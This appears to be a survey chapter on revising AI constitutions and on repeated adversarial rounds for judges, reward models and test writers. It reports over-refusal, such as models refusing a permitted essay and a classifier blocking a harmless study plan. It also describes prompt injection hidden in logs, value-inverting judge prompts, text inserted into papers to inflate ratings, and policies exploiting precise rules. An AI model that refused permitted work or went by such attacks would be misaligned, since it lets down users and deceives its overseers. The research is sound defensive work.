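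## Testing and revising a general constitution

RubricArmor accepts a repair when a flawed answer stops earning full marks. It can use this test because a quality judge has already confirmed the flaw. In hard cases for a general constitution, it is seldom so clear whether a response is flawed. For example, a parent might ask for a home-school science curriculum that leaves out evolution and climate change but still prepares the children for college. One judge may approve of a response that contains only accurate material and respects the family's beliefs. Another may object that deliberately omitting well-established theories is itself a kind of inaccuracy.

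Before changing the constitution, the developer has to work out why the judges disagree. If two principles contradict each other, the developer has to decide which takes priority. If no principle covers the case, the developer has to add one, and if a word is ambiguous, define it. But the constitution's authors may have left the question to the model's judgement on purpose. In that case, both responses are acceptable, and a new rule would only make the model more rigid.

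A mistake in a general constitution can also affect more conversations than a mistake in a rubric. Adding a sentence to the constitution can change how any conversation is graded, so no developer can check a revision against everything it affects.

### Scenarios that force a choice between values

One way to find faults in a constitution is to write requests in which two good principles conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started from 3,307 values that earlier research had identified in real conversations with Claude, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". For each of 150,000 random pairs of values, they had a language model write a user request that forces a trade-off between the two, plus versions in which the user already leans to one side. In one scenario, a user who is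 about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by half. They used three models for the writing because each tends toward its own topics and style. After they removed refusals and incomplete attempts, more than 410,000 scenarios remained.

Twelve models answered them: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and the researchers used this scale to score every response. If $r_i^v$ is the score of model $i$ on value $v$, the disagreement among a set of models $M$ on scenario $x$ is the larger of two standard deviations, one for each value:

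$$D(x,M) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \operatorname{SD}\big(\{r_i^v\}_{i \in M}\big).$$

Zhang and colleagues set the threshold for high disagreement at a standard deviation of 1.5 in the models' scores on a value, which guarantees that at least two responses are three or more points apart. For example, five models that score 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1 have a standard deviation of 1.96. More than 70,000 scenarios showed high disagreement, and removing similar ones left 43,960.

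### Does disagreement point to faults in the text?

To find out, Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. Three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received the whole document and classified each response from the five OpenAI models as compliant or not by majority vote. A verdict of "ambiguous" counted as a failure. The table gives results for 1,000 scenarios of each kind.

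| OpenAI models' responses | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among OpenAI's five |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five comply | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The last row matters most because when all five responses fail, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. If the rules clearly allowed an acceptable answer, at least one of five widely differing responses should comply. When the scenarios are split into finer ranges of disagreement, the share in which all five failed rises from 0.7 per cent at the low end to 9.7 per cent at the high end.

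Disagreement between the models therefore helps developers decide where to look for faults. But even where disagreement was high, at least one response passed in nine out of ten scenarios. A sensitive request could also divide the models and make the judges stricter without any fault in the constitution. The researchers read some of the flagged cases and found real faults, but they don't report what share of the cases had one.

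The judges also disagreed with each other, with any two agreeing on 68 to 77 per cent of responses. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48 per cent, compared with about 36 per cent for each of the others. If one judge's objection is enough to fail a response, the share of scenarios in which all five responses fail rises from 9.7 to as much as 49.4 per cent. Any estimate of how faulty the Model Spec is therefore depends heavily on how strictly the judge reads it. The judges split on the home-school request, for example, where o3 passed the response and Claude 4 Sonnet failed it.

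Some of the constitution's principles contradict each other. When a request could serve either research or harm, refusing violates the principle of assuming good intentions, and answering violates the safety rules. Other principles are too coarse to separate better responses from worse ones. When a user in a dangerous situation asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges passed every response. A constitutional judge that checked only for compliance would reward both kinds of refusal equally, so training would not steer the policy towards the more helpful one.

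A search for scenarios where models disagree misses faults in a constitution when the models all respond the same way. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good, although the Model Spec requires them to present views from any point on a spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence of a tension in the text. OpenAI could resolve it by training the models to write the essay or by amending the text to allow the refusal, but testing more scenarios wouldn't help it choose.

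Models can also disagree for reasons unrelated to a constitution. Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet differed on biology mainly because Anthropic guards Opus with a constitutional classifier, which blocked a harmless request for a study plan in synthetic biology. Rewriting Claude's training principles would not have stopped the classifier from blocking that request.

### Judges from different vendors

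Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, avoid part of this problem by having several models apply the same text to the same conversations. If the models disagree, the wording is more likely to be the cause. The two Cisco researchers write narrow constitutions, each defining one category of harmful content for moderation. The harassment constitution is more than 300 lines long. Under it, a model should flag a conversation only if it involves a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour.

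Their loop has four steps:

1. Models from different vendors label a few hundred conversations. Models from one vendor may share a bias and agree on a wrong reading.
2. Where the labels differ, an AI agent traces the difference to a section of the text and drafts a small change.
3. A person accepts, edits or rejects the change.
4. The models label the same conversations again, to check that the change removed the disagreement and caused no new ones.

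The researchers then tested the constitutions on WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations that they had not used for revision. With a one-paragraph definition of harassment, GPT-5.4 Mini disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 about the user's intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations. With the full constitution, the rate fell to 0.4 per 1,000, a 57-fold drop and the largest in the study. For hateful content, disagreement between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus fell only from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000.

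This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loop, because much of the gain may come from having 300 lines instead of a paragraph. A stricter definition also reduces disagreement automatically. If two judges each flag one conversation in 1,000, they can disagree on at most two of them, and judges instructed never to flag anything would agree perfectly.

Comparing two versions of the harassment constitution is more informative. The first version excluded political criticism so broadly that it missed requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians. After several rounds of revision, the miss rate for harassment on the safety benchmark HarmBench fell from 65 to 48 per cent, and the false alarm rate fell from 1.7 to 1.2 per cent. The F1 score, which combines the share of real cases caught with the share of flags that are correct, rose from 0.47 to 0.65. The published error rates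 imply only about 40 real cases, so the revised version caught roughly seven more than the first.

Human annotators supplied the correct labels for this test, but they also followed a constitution, so their labels aren't an independent standard of what harassment is. They also made mistakes. Three of four annotators did not label a request to download a copyrighted film for free as a non-violent crime, although the constitution for that category lists piracy.

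Further definitions may not remove some of the remaining disagreements. The three strongest models still differed 191 times on WildChat under the full constitutions. In most of the cases that Berlin and Swanda sampled, each model had cited a different provision of the same document. A person could decide such a case only by first deciding how suspicious to be of the user. The researchers had tried to settle that by stating a level of caution for each category, but models given the same level still resolved the same cases differently.

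### General and specific constitutions for robots

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of robots, gives some idea of how much a judge's verdict depends on the constitution's text and how much on the model reading it. The study compared 339 constitutions, many of them written by a language model from examples of danger.

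The process starts with an ordinary picture from a home or office. A model proposes a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator edits the picture accordingly. The model then generates situations and instructions for the new scene, along with rules to prevent harm. One rule forbids a robot to point a running chainsaw at any living being. To build a constitution, the researchers go through a long list of rules and add a rule only if the constitution doesn't already cover it and it creates no ethical conflict.

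They also use a model to amend rules automatically. The model generates a case in which following the rule would be wrong, rewrites the rule to handle that case, and repeats the process. Isaac Asimov's First Law, for example, forbids a robot to injure a human being, which would rule out life-saving surgery. The amended law allows for minimising harm.

In the test, Gemini 1.5 Pro decides whether an instruction violates the constitution, and the researchers compare its answer with people's judgements of whether the instruction is undesirable. They repeat the test with an adversarial prompt telling the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still following its constitution strictly.

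| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement with people, ordinary prompt | Agreement with people, adversarial prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short appeal to a "good person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Three Laws after 10 rounds of amendment | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% |
| The same 32 rules after 5 rounds | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% |
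| 128 generated rules after 10 rounds | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

With an ordinary prompt, the short appeal to a good person did slightly better than a text 300 times as long. The short text relies on the model's own sense of what is good, so it lost 27.5 points when the prompt reversed that sense, while the longest text lost 6.8. (The paper's discussion gives the same two figures for the short text before its amendment.) A specific rule, such as staying inside a fence, doesn't depend on a moral judgement that a prompt could reverse.

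The adversarial prompt is an artificial test, because a policy under training would not have this kind of control over the judge's instructions. Still, the test suggests that a general constitution is only as reliable as the model that applies it. A specific constitution depends less on the model, but at nearly 300,000 characters it is too long for most people to review and adds a lot of computing time to every verdict.

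Amendment helped some texts and harmed others. Averaged over the two prompts, the score for the 32 generated rules rose from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent after five rounds, while the score for Asimov's laws fell from 75.1 to 67.7 per cent after ten. Asimov's laws may have got worse because each exception to a flat prohibition reintroduces a judgement about what counts as less harm. The 128 generated rules got slightly worse after one round and improved only later, so a developer who tested only the first revision would have misjudged the later ones.

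All of these results come from putting the text in a prompt. Sermanet and colleagues did not train a robot's model on any of the constitutions.

### From an attack report to a new principle

*SecureCAI* (Ali, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) does train a model, and revises the model's constitution in response to successful attacks. The model is an assistant that analyses logs, emails and malware for security teams. Attackers can hide instructions in this material, such as a line in a log with an instruction to report nothing unusual. The constitution initially has five principles, including one to keep the analyst's instructions separate from anything written inside the material.

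Each successful attack produces a report with the input, the response, the principles the response broke and the type of attack. A language model reads the reports for one type of attack and drafts a new or refined principle. The researchers test the draft on attacks they have set aside and add it to the constitution if it passes. Newly discovered weaknesses can also lead to retraining.

They tested this loop separately only once, by removing it. Attacks succeeded 8.7 per cent of the time without the loop and 4.3 per cent with it, while accuracy on legitimate tasks barely changed (94.8 and 95.1 per cent). This seems to be the missing evidence that revising a constitution improves the model, but it is weak. The paper doesn't report the number of rounds, any example of a principle that the loop produced, or the variation between training runs. It also gives the same number, 51,750, for the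 training pairs and the test attacks, so the two sets may overlap.

Four kinds of attack that were absent from training succeeded against the full system only 7.9 per cent of the time. Ali and colleagues did not test the version without the loop on these attacks, so the result doesn't show whether the added principles helped.

The paper also reports a high score for adherence to the constitution under attack. That score is the average similarity between a numerical representation of the response and those of the principles. A response can break a principle while discussing the same subject, so similarity is weak evidence of compliance. The same score determines which response in a training pair counts as better.

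### Who should change the text, and when

Anthropic describes a slower kind of revision in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. The company says it expects to make important changes and that parts of the document will probably look mistaken in hindsight. It asks Claude models for feedback on the text. It also sets a few hard constraints that are meant to hold no matter how persuasive the argument for crossing them is.

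Frequent edits are also hard to carry through to training. With the method of Bai and colleagues, a developer has to relabel every comparison that an edit affects and refit the reward model, or the policy will train partly on the old rule. A judge that reads the constitution directly applies the new text at once, so the reward changes mid-run. Both are reasons to collect proposed changes and make them between training runs, unless the fault is serious.

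In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) ask who has the authority to make such changes for publicly developed national models, using Denmark as their example. They warn that a constitution that is "too fluid loses its function as a constraint", while one that is too rigid comes to misrepresent the society it was written for. As a compromise, they propose keeping commitments to human rights and democratic values relatively fixed and opening the rest to regular revision. Citizens would propose and contest provisions, and a joint committee of citizens and developers would decide.

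The committee labels each provision settled, contested or underdetermined. A provision is settled if people broadly accept it. It is contested if informed people still disagree about it after deliberation, the disagreement is about values rather than facts, and a group holds the dissenting view, not just individuals. For contested provisions, the constitution includes the minority's wording beside the main one. A provision is underdetermined if it deliberately leaves a matter open, for example when the countries where the model operates have conflicting laws.

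These labels would help a developer avoid treating every disagreement as a defect. The home-school request, for instance, might fall under a contested provision. But the judge still has to score the response, and Beltoft and colleagues leave the model's behaviour on contested matters to those who train and deploy it. A judge could give equal scores to responses that follow either wording, so that training would not favour either wording.

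The evidence for their process is a simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers. The process withstood malicious citizens until they exceeded 55 per cent of the population if they proposed harmful provisions, or 80 per cent if they only flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement. Much of this resilience follows from the simulation's assumptions. All the developers are honest, so even if half the citizens are malicious, about three quarters of the committee is honest. Every provision also has a hidden label, harmful or not, which honest members identify correctly 85 per cent of the time, whereas real disputes over values are hard precisely because no such label exists.

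The committee couldn't keep up even when everyone was honest. It handled 20 items per round, and after 100 rounds an average of 465 were still waiting. At 20 per round, it would need almost 2,200 rounds to get through the 43,960 scenarios from Zhang and colleagues' search. Automated testing can produce hard cases far faster than people can deliberate about them, so in practice a program will select the few that people see.

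### What case-by-case revision adds to a text

Some faults can only be fixed by changing a constitution's text. When Berlin and Swanda considered a request for an article claiming that the death toll of the Armenian Genocide was grossly inflated, they found that their hate-speech constitution covers the glorification of hate but not genocide denial. A more capable judge would still have to guess what they wanted. Revision is the right response to such cases, which are valuable because they expose decisions that nobody has made.

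New principles can also conflict with existing ones. Thirty-two principles form 496 pairs, and 128 form 8,128, so checking each new principle against all the others soon becomes a large task. In Berlin and Swanda's work, a minority of the suggested changes conflicted with earlier rulings or unrelated sections, and human reviewers had to correct or discard them. Sermanet and colleagues check for conflicts when they first assemble a constitution, but they report that later amendments made the rules increasingly general and similar.

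A constitution revised in response to attacks can become biased towards whatever the attacker looks for. As described, SecureCAI tests a new principle only on attacks before adding it, so a principle requiring the model to refuse every request would pass. As with rubrics and Constitutional Classifiers, developers need to test each revision on legitimate requests too, preferably ones that resemble the attacks.

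Test scenarios can also underrepresent serious risks. The models that wrote Zhang and colleagues' scenarios refused many dangerous requests, so the collection has few cases involving real biological or chemical risk. A developer who revised a constitution using only this collection would spend most of the effort on milder conflicts.

Automation also affects which values end up in the constitution. The easiest way to make judges agree is often to adopt the reading that most of them already favour. If OpenAI amended its Model Spec to permit the refusal to write about vaccines, the violation would disappear without any change in how models behave. That may be the right decision, but a loop that counts disagreements or violations would record an improvement even if it were the wrong one. Human approval offers some protection if the reviewer considers what the rule ought to be, and not only whether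 the amendment resolves the case.

### The missing training comparison

Berlin and Swanda give fairly good evidence that revision made a text clearer to its judges, and Sermanet and colleagues show that some amendments bring verdicts closer to human opinion. Neither study trained a policy on the text before and after revision. Zhang and colleagues did not revise the Model Spec, and Beltoft and colleagues left training for future work. SecureCAI's single comparison is the only one here that involves trained models, and it was on a narrow task where people seldom dispute the right answer. We lack evidence that revising a general constitution in response to hard cases produces a better-behaved model.

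A clearer text might not have that effect. OpenAI trained all five of its models in the stress test to follow the same specification, yet at least one of them failed to comply in almost a quarter of the random scenarios. Differences in data, model size and training can outweigh an improvement in wording. More precise rules could also make exploitation easier. If a rule defines harassment by three elements, the model being trained could learn to write abuse that lacks one of them and still receive full reward.

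A direct test would be to train three copies of the same policy: one with the original constitution, one with the version revised after hard cases, and one with a version that the authors had expanded to the same length without seeing those cases. The third copy is necessary because extra detail may help regardless of where it comes from. People who had read none of the three texts would then compare the policies' responses to the kinds of conflict that prompted the revision and to ordinary requests that the revision wasn't meant to affect.

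## Repeated rounds compared with fixed tests or a single batch

Most experiments on repeated testing compare a judge that has gone through several rounds of attack and repair with one that nobody attacked, so they don't show whether a single batch of hard cases or a good fixed set of tests would have worked just as well. To find out, an experiment has to vary only whether the attacks continue.

### What a fair comparison needs

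Repeated rounds can seem to improve a judge when the gain comes only from having more cases. Suppose a developer trains one judge on 1,000 hard cases from a single round and another on 5,000 cases from five rounds. A new attacker fools the first judge 50 per cent of the time and the second 27 per cent of the time. Suppose also that each doubling of the number of cases lowers the attacker's success rate by 10 points, no matter when the developer collects them. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 cases is 2.3 doublings, which accounts for the whole 23-point difference, so a single round of 5,000 cases would have given the same 27 per cent.

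The missing control is a judge trained on a single batch of 5,000 cases that all target the original judge. If five rounds still produce a better judge than this control, the advantage comes from aiming later attacks at a repaired judge. Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds because their attack no longer succeeded. They added new cases in each round, so their results don't separate the effect of attacking a repaired judge from the effect of training on more cases.

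Compute should also be equal, because each round needs another search and another refit, and the same resources could support a larger judge. The attackers in the final test should be new to both judges. Otherwise the judge with more rounds has an advantage, since it has trained on the later attacker's work. The evaluator should have played no part in training. If the judge supplies a training reward, the researchers should evaluate the resulting policy as well as the judge.

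### Twenty rounds with people as attackers

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams et al., 2021) describes the closest experiment, though it involves neither a reward model nor a policy. It studied a classifier that reads a paragraph and decides whether a second sentence follows from it. Three separate groups of paid workers wrote the sentences. One group saw no model. Another saw the predictions of a frozen classifier and earned a bonus for each sentence that fooled it. The third had the same incentive, but the researchers retrained its classifier after every round on everything the group had written so far.

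Each group wrote 550 sentences per round for 20 rounds, all about the same ten paragraphs. Other workers labelled every sentence without seeing the writer's answer, and the researchers discarded sentences on which the workers disagreed. The researchers then trained a separate copy of the same starting model on each group's data. For the main test, they and five other specialists wrote about 1,000 new examples without consulting any model.

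Ordinary sentences produced the best classifier for the first four rounds, but by round 20 the order had reversed. The classifier trained on the updated-model group's data reached 84.4 per cent accuracy and made 26 per cent fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences, which implies that the ordinary sentences gave about 79 per cent. The frozen-model group came in between, and all the differences were statistically significant. Only the comparison between the frozen-model and updated-model groups isolates the effect of continuing to update the model. The updated-model group did better, even though it ended with slightly fewer usable examples.

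| | No model | Frozen model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples left after label checks | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| Similarity of each example to its nearest neighbour (lower is more varied) | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Accuracy of a different classifier trained on the data | 83.1% | 84.6% | 85.8% |

The similarity scores suggest that updating helped by making workers vary their attacks. Workers facing a frozen classifier could earn bonuses by repeating the same trick, and their sentences were the most alike. After retraining removed a trick, workers had to find another, and their sentences became steadily more complex. The last row shows that the data also helped a newer model that nobody had attacked, although updating had a smaller advantage there.

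As the classifier improved, workers fooled it less often, but it still had many faults. People scored 93.2 per cent on the specialists' test, almost nine percentage points above the best classifier.

The benefit also did not extend to two standard test sets about other material, where all three final classifiers did about as well as the classifier had before any of this training. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one because people took longer to write and check it, but Wallace and colleagues still consider adversarial examples better value.

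### One round with little general benefit

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) was a larger study with a less favourable result. Workers wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages and were randomly assigned either to try to fool one of two question-answering models or to write without seeing a model. Base pay was $0.75 for five questions, plus $0.15 for each question that fooled the model. The study cost about $50,000.

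The researchers matched the training sets by the number of questions about each passage. If three questions about a passage had fooled the model, they put those three in one set, three random questions from the same adversarial group in another, and three ordinary questions in a third. Each set built around the model BERT had about 11,300 training questions.

Training on adversarial questions usually improved results on other adversarial tests. On three such tests, the model RoBERTa's share of exactly correct answers was 6 to 10 percentage points higher after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on ordinary questions. On 12 other datasets, training on ordinary questions mostly worked better. BERT did significantly better with ordinary training on nine of the 12. On biomedical questions, for example, it answered 35.1 per cent correctly after ordinary training and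 23.5 per cent after training on questions that had fooled it.

The bonus changed what people asked. The ordinary development set had 148 questions beginning with "when", compared with 50 in the set that fooled BERT, probably because workers noticed that BERT was good at dates. Questions that needed numerical reasoning became more common. One worker asked for a number one less than the largest number in the passage, which is difficult for the model but has little practical use.

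Questions chosen at random from the adversarial group generally trained better models than the questions that had fooled the model. On the biomedical questions, BERT reached 30.3 per cent with the random selection. The random selection also did better when Kaushik and colleagues added the questions to 23,100 ordinary ones (34.9 against 31.7 per cent), although ordinary questions still did best. Adv-RM and REFORM keep only attacks that succeed, so they may discard useful examples. Adding some correctly labelled failed attacks to a reward model's training data would take little extra work to try.

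### Why the two studies differ

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Kaushik and colleagues ran one round against frozen models. Wallace and colleagues also found that ordinary data worked better at first, but that adversarial data eventually worked better on the material it covered. Neither study found a general benefit on unrelated material.

The studies also differed greatly in coverage. By the end, Wallace and colleagues had roughly 700 examples for each paragraph, while Kaushik and colleagues had about three training questions per passage in the BERT sets. Attackers who write 700 examples can work through most of the ways to misread a paragraph, whereas three examples mostly shift the training data towards whatever the model finds hard. A judge for open-ended conversation is much closer to the three-example case, because any realistic number of hard cases would cover only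 a small part of what users ask.

No later study appears to have compared frozen and updated models over so many rounds. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) describes four rounds of attack on a German hate-speech classifier, which raised its F1 score by almost 20 points both on the new data and on a separate test suite. With equal amounts of data, rounds of hand-written examples were more effective than the others, and a mixture of rounds with different collection methods gave the most consistent gains. Part of the benefit of repeated rounds may therefore come from changing the method of attack, which a developer could also do within a single large batch.

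A model can also generate more data by imitating attacks people have already written. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023) reports results for one round of a public adversarial dataset. Training on the human attacks raised accuracy on that round's test from 21 to 44 per cent, and adding the best imitations raised it to 51. No one had attacked the retrained model in between, so the extra seven points came only from having more data. However, adding the imitations lowered accuracy on two ordinary test sets by a further 7 and 11 points.

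### How often to refit a reward model

Several recent studies vary the number or timing of reward-model updates, but they use ordinary responses instead of deliberate attacks. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) refits the reward model as the policy moves away from the responses in the original comparisons. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, a gold judge preferred the policy's summaries 59.7 per cent of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning. This rose to 68.6 per cent with two iterations of the method, 71.7 with three, 74.4 with four and 74.9 with five. The fifth iteration added only half a point, although each figure comes from a single run.

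Longer gaps between refits gave a higher gold score, both at the end of training and at the same distance from the starting model. A likely reason is that the training algorithm compares each response's reward with an estimate of the expected reward, and each refit makes that estimate wrong. The estimate's error was high for roughly the first 20,000 samples after a refit, so a developer who refits too soon trains the policy largely on bad estimates. Short gaps may still be preferable when the total number of policy updates is small.

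*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), by contrast, describes a gain from refreshing that grows as the interval between refreshes shrinks. But each refresh in that scheme retrains both the reward model and the policy from their starting points, so frequent refreshes soon take too much compute. The paper's own algorithm avoids this by updating both models a little at a time. The best interval probably depends on how much compute a refresh takes and how quickly policy training recovers from it.

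Data from a deployed chat system suggest that a reward model can go out of date quickly. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), reward models ranked only 50 to 55 per cent of pairs correctly in later batches of interactive conversations, where guessing would give 50. Adding a new batch to the training data improved accuracy on that batch but did little for earlier ones. This supports regular updates over one large collection at the start. The low accuracy doesn't show that the policy had found exploits, because the conversations and preferences may also have changed.

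*Fake it till You Make it* (2025) likewise reports that a reward model for image-generating diffusion models improved in every round when updated on the latest outputs, though the gains shrank. No published study seems to have varied only the number of adversarial rounds for a language reward model.

### Three rounds against one for a paper-reviewing judge

*SafeReview* (Xin, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compares continuing and stopping more directly, in an experiment with a language-model judge. The experiment started with DeepReviewer-14B, which writes reviews of scientific papers and rates them from 1 to 10. An attacker based on the model Qwen3-4B writes sentences to insert into a paper and is rewarded according to how much they raise the rating.

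To repair the judge, the researchers have it review each paper with and without the inserted text. They then use direct preference optimisation to train it to prefer the review of the clean paper when it reads the altered one. This needs no human labels, but it teaches the judge only to ignore the insertion. If the review of the clean paper was poor, the judge learns to reproduce it.

The full method alternates between attacker and judge three times. The control, called static, trains the judge once on first-round attacks. The researchers tested both on papers from a different conference, using the original attacker and two others, one based on a larger Qwen model and one on a small Llama model. The table gives the share of papers the conference had rejected but the judge accepted, followed by the rank correlation between the judge's ratings and human ratings.

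| Attacker in the test | No defence | One batch | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3%, 0.354 | 40.5%, 0.343 | 38.2%, 0.409 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.4%, 0.339 | 46.6%, 0.349 | 45.3%, 0.396 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.6%, 0.359 | 40.6%, 0.343 | 37.0%, 0.392 |

Three rounds did better than one batch in every row, but the first batch accounted for most of the reduction in inflated acceptances from the two Qwen attackers. The judge's overall acceptance rate can be calculated from the paper's error rates and the conference's true acceptance rate of about 34 per cent. Against the smaller Qwen attacker, it was about 57 per cent with no defence and 48 per cent after either one batch or three rounds. Against the larger Qwen attacker, it was 66 per cent with no defence, 55 per cent after one batch and 56 per cent after three rounds. The later rounds reduced it much further only against the Llama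 attacker, from about 50 to 47 per cent.

The later rounds mainly improved the ranking. Resistance to attack can explain only part of that improvement, because the judge's correlation with human ratings also rose on clean papers, from 0.365 to 0.391 after three rounds. The paper doesn't report the clean-paper correlation for the one-batch judge. More training may explain the better ranking. In a separate analysis, the correlation under attack rose from 0.352 after 10 repair steps to 0.409 after 30, a gain about as large as the advantage of three rounds over one.

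Each iteration had 30 such steps and took about 14 GPU hours for the attacker and two hours for the judge, so the full method used roughly three times the compute of a single iteration. Xin and colleagues don't show that the static judge trained for as long or on as many attacks. A static judge with 90 steps and three times as many first-round attacks would have been a better control. Even after the extra rounds, the final attacker still changed between 17 and 30 per cent of decisions, depending on the quality of the paper.

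### A test writer that trains alongside the policy

For programming, the judge can be a set of tests, and hard cases are inputs on which a faulty program fails. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains two models together. The coder, which is the policy, writes eight programs for each question. The tester reads each program and writes sets of five tests, each with an input and an expected output. The system runs every test on a reference solution, corrects wrong expected outputs and discards tests that don't run or that repeat others. A wrong expected output can therefore affect the coder's reward only if the reference solution is wrong.

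A tester that earned reward only for making programs fail would have little reason to predict outputs correctly. One that earned reward only for correct tests would write trivial ones. The reward therefore combines the share of valid tests, $V$, with a measure of difficulty:

$$R_T = \alpha V + (1-\alpha)\,\tfrac{1}{2}\big(P_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{new}} + 1\big).$$

$P_{\text{old}}$ is the share of stored tests that the program passes, and $P_{\text{new}}$ is the share of new tests that it passes. Suppose that $\alpha = 0.5$, 80 per cent of the tester's tests are valid, and the program passes 70 per cent of the old tests but only 40 per cent of the new ones. The tester earns $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.65 = 0.725$. If the new tests were all valid but so trivial that the program always passed them, the tester would earn $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.35 = 0.675$. This small difference is enough to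 favour the harder tests because training compares rewards within a group. The researchers found that equal weights worked best for both models.

The stored tests come from the Mistake Book, a list of tests that programs for the same question have failed. Half of the coder's reward depends on these tests and half on the new ones, so the coder can't gain by repairing one bug and reintroducing another. Each failure raises a test's count, each pass lowers it, and the test leaves the list when the count reaches zero. In their grant experiment, Bou and colleagues drew 1,024 of the 3,072 examples in each judge update from their replay buffer.

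The tester and coder start from the same model but train separately. If a single model wrote both programs and tests, it could earn more reward by writing tests that its own programs pass easily. Self-play systems prevent this by hiding the program from the model when it writes tests, which makes the tests generic. With two models and opposed rewards, the tester gains nothing by writing easy tests, so it can safely read the program. In one example, a program meant to find all distinct triplets of numbers with a given sum passed the fixed tests, even though it listed some triplets twice. The trained tester exposed the bug with inputs that repeat the same number many times.

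### Live tests and frozen tests

Wang and colleagues trained policies of three sizes and measured the share of correct programs on three public benchmarks, averaged below.

| Source of tests during training | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.21% | 60.84% | 68.35% |
| Fixed tests supplied with the questions | 56.23% | 65.14% | 70.37% |
| Self-play | 55.88% | 64.67% | 70.39% |
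| Code-A1 | 56.95% | 66.15% | 70.72% |

Code-A1 beats the fixed tests by 0.35 to 1.01 points. The paper describes these tests as human-annotated, but they come with questions from KodCode, whose title describes it as a synthetic dataset, so people may not have written all the tests.

Another comparison better isolates the effect of continuing to update the tests. The researchers had the trained tester write a fixed set of tests, then trained a new 1.5-billion-parameter coder only on that set. It reached 56.75 per cent, 0.20 points below the coder that trained alongside the tester. Training on tests from the untrained tester gave 55.40 per cent. So nearly three quarters of Code-A1's advantage over the supplied tests remained when the trained tester's tests were fixed. On one of the three benchmarks, the coder with fixed tests did better than the coder with changing tests. The paper doesn't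 report how much results varied between training runs, and the 0.20-point difference could easily be chance.

This suggests that a developer could run the contest once, keep the tests and reuse them for other policies of similar ability. The developer would still need adversarial training to produce the tests, because the tester learned to write them by competing with a coder. The experiment didn't cover much stronger policies, which might make different mistakes.

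When the researchers removed the Mistake Book, the record of earlier failures, the coder's average fell to 55.78 per cent, below the 56.23 per cent it reached with the supplied tests. Hiding the program from the tester lowered the average to 55.00 per cent. Changing tests therefore beat fixed ones only when they targeted the current policy and retained the old failures.

The comparison between Code-A1 and fixed tests doesn't match the number of tests or the amount of compute. Code-A1 trains a second model, which can write up to 320 tests per question at each step, whereas a typical fixed set has three to five, according to the paper. The method also needs a reference solution for every question, and the researchers tried it only on short Python functions.

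### How the comparisons measure up

| Comparison | Equal number of cases | Equal compute | New attacks or problems in the test | Evaluator outside training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues, updated or frozen classifier | Yes | Nearly, for the final training | Yes | Yes | Updating better by round 20 |
| SafeReview, three rounds or one | Not shown | No | New attackers, same method | Yes | Better ranking, little further drop in acceptances |
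| Code-A1, live tests or supplied tests | No | No | Yes | Yes | Live better by 0.35 to 1.01 points |
| Code-A1, live tests or frozen tests from its own tester | Not shown | No | Yes | Yes | Live better by 0.20 points |

Kaushik and colleagues met all four conditions, but they compared adversarial with ordinary data in a single round, so their study doesn't directly test the effect of continuing for more rounds. The refitting studies vary the number of rounds but don't use hard cases. Neither the Auditor nor RubricArmor has a control that separates the effect of repetition from that of quantity. The Auditor's developers froze it before policy training, and RubricArmor's accuracy levelled off within eight rounds.

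Only the Code-A1 comparisons measure a trained policy, and the one that comes closest to isolating the contribution of continued rounds shows the smallest effect in the table. The only comparison with equal numbers of cases found a clear benefit, but for a classifier whose task covered just ten paragraphs. Continued rounds are therefore most promising for judges with a narrow task, where attackers can cover much of the range of possible inputs. For a general reward model or constitutional judge, a developer should first try spending the same budget on one larger and more varied batch.

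## Harms of continued challenge, and methods that leave the judge fixed

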